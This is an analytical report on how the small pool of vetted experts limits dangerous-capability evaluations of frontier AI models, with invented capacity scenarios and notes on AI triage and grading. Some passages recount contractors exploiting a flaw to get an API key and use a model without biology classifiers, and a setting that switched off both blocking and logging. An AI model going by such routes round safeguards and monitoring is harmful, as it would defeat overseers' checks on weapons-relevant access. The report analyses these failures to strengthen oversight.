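Errors in cyber tests mostly make a model look weaker than it is. A random flag is nearly impossible to guess, so false successes are rare once evaluators have dealt with the shortcuts. False failures are common. Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every ExploitGym task, and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, so a model that fails may have been right to give up. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the vulnerability unexploitable. A specialist could check a sample of those abandoned attempts to estimate how much of the remaining 80% or so of the benchmark is within reach.

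People and models that judge cybersecurity hazards also get feedback. Weeks or months after Claude rates a flaw, a maintainer confirms or rejects the rating, and an evaluator can use thousands of these verdicts to measure and improve a grader. A biologist who rates a weapons plan as feasible never learns whether the rating was right.

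## How far a small pool of experts can stretch

In both fields, specialists make the final judgement about hazard, so their number and the hours they can spare limit how many models anyone can assess properly. Giving the supporting work to AI raises that limit only if specialists were doing that work themselves.

### How few people do the judging

Outside reviewers were concerned that fewer than ten experts may have judged Mythos 5.1, and they wanted Anthropic to recruit more. They also thought that methods needing this much expert time might become impractical as models improve faster.

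Chemistry panels are especially small. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two experts for that model's chemical red teaming. Uplift trials are also small, and few developers run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

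Cybersecurity can draw on more people, since banks, software companies and governments all employ specialists to look for flaws, but those specialists also have far more to judge. Six outside firms check the vulnerabilities that Claude finds, and in November more than 28,000 findings were still waiting for review.

Some of the organisations that employ assessors are growing. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025, but doesn't give the number of staff. METR was hiring in August 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #181*). CAISI's position looked weaker. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 CSIS paper, argues that the Trump administration's proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI even though the administration's AI plan depended on it.

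The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of qualified people rather than money. At $200 an hour, the middle of the range that the outside reviewers gave for a researcher's pay, even 150 hours of expert time costs $30,000, a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Higher pay would draw some expert hours away from universities and drug companies, but it can't quickly create more chemists with experience in weapons defence. First-hand knowledge of weapons programmes is rarer still. The United States employed about 4,500 people on biological weapons during the Second World War, according to CSIS, but it ended the programme in 1969, so anyone who worked on it is now well past retirement age.

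Experts also have to pass vetting before they see hazardous output, and a government clearance usually takes months. In September Anthropic published two system cards three weeks apart. A developer on that schedule can't wait until a model is ready to test before looking for experts, so it needs a pool of people who have already passed vetting.

### How much there is to judge

Anthropic published six system cards between 9 June and 9 November 2026.

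| Date | Models | Days since the previous card | Anthropic's view of the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | | Below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 | Does not advance the frontier |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 39 | Below CB-2, with modest gains over Mythos 5 |
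| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 | Below CB-2, and only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 48 | Below CB-2 |

That is one card every 31 days on average from a single company. Other developers add to the total, and their deadlines can coincide. OpenAI released Astra within days of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1.

Besides assessing models before release, Anthropic writes regular risk reports covering all its models and now reviews a model before its own staff begin using it. thezvi describes this early review as much shorter than the one before release, consisting mostly of discussions among key people and drawing most of its evidence from older versions of the model. The August risk report also covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which The Next Web reports is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release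 tests.

Outside reviewers may have to assess the same report more than once. METR (2026) wrote a second version of its review of Anthropic's February report to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final wording affected its opinions. Governments may also add to the demand for reviewers. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage external evaluators.

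Anthropic has changed its CB-2 threshold in a way that probably reduces the number of people qualified to judge whether a model meets it. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. It now covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Anthropic says its models may already give significant help without meeting the new definition. Many biologists could tell whether a model is helpful, but far fewer know what the scarcest specialists contribute to a project.

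### What the split saves

A simple formula gives the size of the gain:

Assessments per year = expert hours available ÷ expert hours per assessment

Suppose that 12 vetted experts can each give 100 hours a year, and that an assessment takes 150 hours of their time, with 60 spent judging hazard and 90 on supporting work such as formatting questions, fixing tools and drafting. These numbers are invented. Together the experts have 1,200 hours, enough for 8 assessments a year. If AI takes over all the supporting work, they can do 20.

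| Invented scenario | Expert hours per assessment | Assessments per year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do their own supporting work | 150 | 8 |
| AI does all the supporting work | 60 | 20 |
| The same, but experts spend 20 hours checking the AI's work | 80 | 15 |
| AI does the supporting work, but harder models double the judgement time | 120 | 10 |
| Judgement time doubles and experts also spend 20 hours checking | 140 | 8 |

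Judgement time could easily double. Mythos 5.1 tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch, and a better model's mistakes may be even harder to spot. If judgement took two and a half times as long as it does now, there would be no gain at all.

The split also saves expert time only on work that experts were doing. If engineers and coordinators already did 80 of the 90 supporting hours, each assessment took 70 expert hours, and the pool could complete 17 assessments a year. Automation would raise that to 20. The developer would save just as much labour overall but would still be short of experts.

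There is little evidence on which case is closer to the truth. In early 2024, Chen, Holub and Tice interviewed nine biosecurity experts about their daily work and estimated that language models had high potential to affect about half of their tasks, such as gathering information from papers, reviewing safety forms and writing memos. But they counted tasks, not hours, and the experts had ordinary biosecurity jobs, while an expert hired by a developer for a few days of red teaming may do almost no supporting work.

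Better infrastructure could still save some of that expert's time. In the planning exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that came from the software around the model, not necessarily the model itself. The exercise's labour also grew from about 144 hours in September, when nine people worked for 16 hours, to about 512 in November, when each of two scenarios had 16 participants working for 16 hours. Some of the November participants may have been specialists in using AI rather than in biology. Mowshowitz quotes both the complaints and the participant numbers from Anthropic's card.

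The formula treats experts as interchangeable, but a virologist can't stand in for a chemist. Suppose 3 of the 12 experts are chemists and each assessment needs 20 hours of chemistry. The chemists have 300 hours a year between them, so the pool can complete only 15 assessments a year, however much time the biologists have left. A developer should therefore automate the chemists' supporting work first and recruit chemists before biologists.

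Developers could use the saved hours to assess each model more thoroughly rather than to run more assessments. With 12 models a year to judge, the hypothetical pool could spend 100 hours on each instead of 60, enough for a second, blind rating of each scenario.

### Cheaper tests leave more to read

Evaluators run more tests when tests cost less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, and reports that the new models produce output up to 30% faster. AI agents can also build the extra test configurations.

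Most of this extra output need not take any expert time. If a program marks the answers, more runs reduce the margin of error. But a single dangerous answer matters, and an average can hide it. Suppose experts spend half of the 60 judgement hours reading transcripts. If extra testing triples the number of transcripts and the experts keep reading the same share, their reading time rises from 30 hours to 90. The total becomes 120 hours, and capacity falls from 20 assessments to 10 even though the model is no harder to judge.

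Experts have to read a smaller share of the runs as testing grows. Nobody could have read all 141,006 cyber runs that Anthropic searched after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Letting AI choose what experts read

AI triage saves the most time. A model reads everything, discards what is harmless and passes the rest to a specialist, perhaps with notes. SecureBio has built a triage tool for a related job, sorting suspicious genetic sequences that a monitoring programme has found in environmental samples. According to Mueller and Donoughe, the tool analyses each sequence, adds facts and context, and sends the most important cases to an expert.

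The risk is that the model discards something important. Anthropic uses two stages of AI filtering to monitor its own staff's use of Claude, and its researchers read about 50 of the cases that remain each week. According to thezvi, the later stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two instances lost most of the true ones. An evaluator who tunes a filter until the queue is short enough to read may lose true cases in the same way. It is safer to measure how many planted severe cases reach the experts before setting the length of the queue.

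Correcting AI marks with an expert-marked sample saves marking time, but marking the sample still takes many hours. SciHazard's markers needed about an hour and a half per answer, so 200 answers would take almost 300 hours, five times the judgement budget in the invented example. A sample of 40 would just fit the budget, but it would give a rough estimate and probably miss rare mistakes.

An audit can also mislead evaluators about work it did not cover. The vendor WaveSpeed reports that expert contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. In the larger review by outside firms, only 62% of the findings that Claude had rated High or Critical were still rated that severe after review. The software, the reviewers and the mix of ratings may all have differed, so the two results need not conflict. But an evaluator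 who relied on the small audit would have trusted Claude's ratings too much.

### Over-reliance and loss of practice

An expert who reads AI summaries instead of transcripts can review many more cases, but a summary may leave out a detail that would have changed the verdict. Chen and colleagues' interviewees complained that language models could not identify which considerations mattered most. Mythos 5.2 still has that weakness, so it might write an accurate summary that omits an unusual reagent a chemist would have noticed.

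People also tend to accept a confident account. Anthropic, for example, found that some testers of Mythos 5.1 carried its errors into their plans. A specialist knows enough to challenge a summary but may not do so with 40 more to read that afternoon.

Evaluators can test whether experts can rely on AI summaries by giving one group of experts the full transcripts of some planted cases and another group the summaries, then comparing how many severe cases each group catches. If the groups do equally well, the summaries are safe to use for that kind of case. If the summary group catches fewer, experts should use the summaries only to find the passages worth reading in the transcripts.

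Loss of practice would take longer to appear. Specialists who mark hundreds of answers learn what a model usually gets wrong and how an ordinary answer reads. If AI does the marking and passes on only the alarming cases, experts lose that background and may begin to find too many answers alarming, or too few. Junior scientists lose more, because they would have learned to assess models by marking and writing questions. The developers have not measured either effect in their published assessments, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

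Giving the experts a modest amount of routine work would be a worthwhile precaution. If each of the 12 experts spent 10 hours a year marking ordinary answers from start to finish, the pool would lose 120 hours, and capacity would fall from 20 assessments to 18. Little of that time would be wasted, because the marks would also serve as a random sample for checking the AI grader.

### Assessing some models less thoroughly

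A developer can save expert time by giving weaker models a lighter assessment. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 did not advance its frontier and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. If Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 needed only 15 hours of judgement each and the other four models in the table needed 60 each, the six assessments would take 270 hours instead of 360, a saving of a quarter.

Deciding which models are weaker before running the expensive tests is difficult. Developers mostly rely on automated scores, which can miss differences that appear when people use the models. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview generally matched or only slightly exceeded earlier models on Anthropic's automated virology tests. But in an uplift trial, people using it made an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. A company that skipped the trial because the automated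 scores were similar would have missed this drop of about one-third.

If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer might skip the full assessment every time and end up with a model much more capable than the last one experts examined. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which experts had examined three weeks earlier, so a lighter assessment was reasonable. The same approach would be less reasonable for a third or fourth model in the same line.

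Anthropic may also spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place. This makes sense for CB-1, where the verdict would change little. But safety then depends on the protections working, and some of Anthropic's did not work for eleven months.

### Sharing experts and giving them longer

Several developers can use the same assessors, which avoids vetting the same people repeatedly and lets the assessors compare models from different companies. SecureBio already works this way to a large extent. It licenses its tests to several developers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited them in model cards or risk frameworks. It also has a contract with CAISI and is part of another with the EU's AI Office. CSIS wants CAISI to draw on other US agencies and the international network of AI safety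 institutes in a similar way, to test AI tools that design biological sequences.

Developers who share a panel of experts also share its mistakes. If one expert in ten would get a world-class insight out of a model, a panel of eight has a 43% chance of including no such expert. If three developers have equally capable models, the chance that all three miss the danger is about 8% (0.43³) with separate panels but 43% with one shared panel. Rival developers also have to trust the same assessors with secrets about their products, and an assessor who depends on the companies' fees may hesitate to give a harsh verdict. SecureBio's grants from charitable funders reduce that pressure.

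Shared experts are also busier when deadlines coincide. An expert who gives 100 hours a year gives about two hours a week. If 12 experts split 60 hours of judgement, each does five hours, which takes two and a half weeks at their usual pace. Assessing two models at once would take five weeks. A longer testing window doesn't reduce the work, but it lets part-time experts do it without rushing and gives them time to ask a question or repeat a calculation.

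More testing time would not solve every problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had only a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. But METR was also reaching the limits of its method, so more days with the same tasks would have helped only a little.

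Delay also causes problems, because developers want to release and staff may already be using the model while outsiders wait for access. Starting earlier avoids some of this. Anthropic's red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, so they could work before the final model existed. Someone then has to check that the final version is not more capable than the one they tested, but automated tests can do most of the checking.

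### Adding people, and what their access costs

Generalists with AI support can be added fastest. If they took over half of the 60 judgement hours by reading transcripts and rejecting plans with obvious errors, the hypothetical pool could handle 40 assessments. The real gain would be smaller, because generalists are also the most likely to accept an AI's mistake, and specialists would have to recheck some of their rejections.

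Training new specialists takes time before it saves any. If the pool takes on four trainees who each need 50 hours of an experienced assessor's time, capacity falls from 20 to 16 in the first year, then rises to 26 once each trainee can contribute 100 hours. Anthropic's use of its STEM Fellows as red teamers could be a start, especially if experienced experts rate the same scenarios and discuss any differences in the ratings with them.

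Each expert added to the pool is another person with access to models that may help with weapons, and a company can lose track of such access badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's contractor platforms had run without biology filters for eleven months. In that time, roughly 50,000 contractors produced around 133 million exchanges, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

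The Next Web traces the gap to a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached a reviewer. Reading it all afterwards at one exchange a minute would have taken a person more than two million hours, so Anthropic had to rely on Claude for most of the reading. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

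After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors on the same platforms had also gained unauthorized access by exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

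These contractors were a mass workforce screened by outside vendors, so the lesson for an expert panel is mostly that risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose one person in 5,000 would misuse it. A workforce of 50,000 would include about ten such people. A pool of 12 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one, and a pool of 60 would still have only about a 1 in 80 chance. Expanding an expert pool fivefold therefore adds little risk if the vetting stays as strict, but much more if the developer relaxes it to recruit faster.

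Expert assessors need the blocking filters turned off but never the logging, and Anthropic's setting controlled both. A developer should separate the two and test each route into the model before anyone uses it, by sending a harmless request that should trigger the filter and checking that it appears in the log. Access should also belong to a named person and expire when the assessment ends.

Developers may already know some of the experts they need. Anthropic vets biomedical researchers who want to use Mythos for beneficial work, and it recently expanded that programme. Researchers who have passed this vetting could be good candidates for an assessment panel, though they would need a stricter check before working with a helpful-only model.
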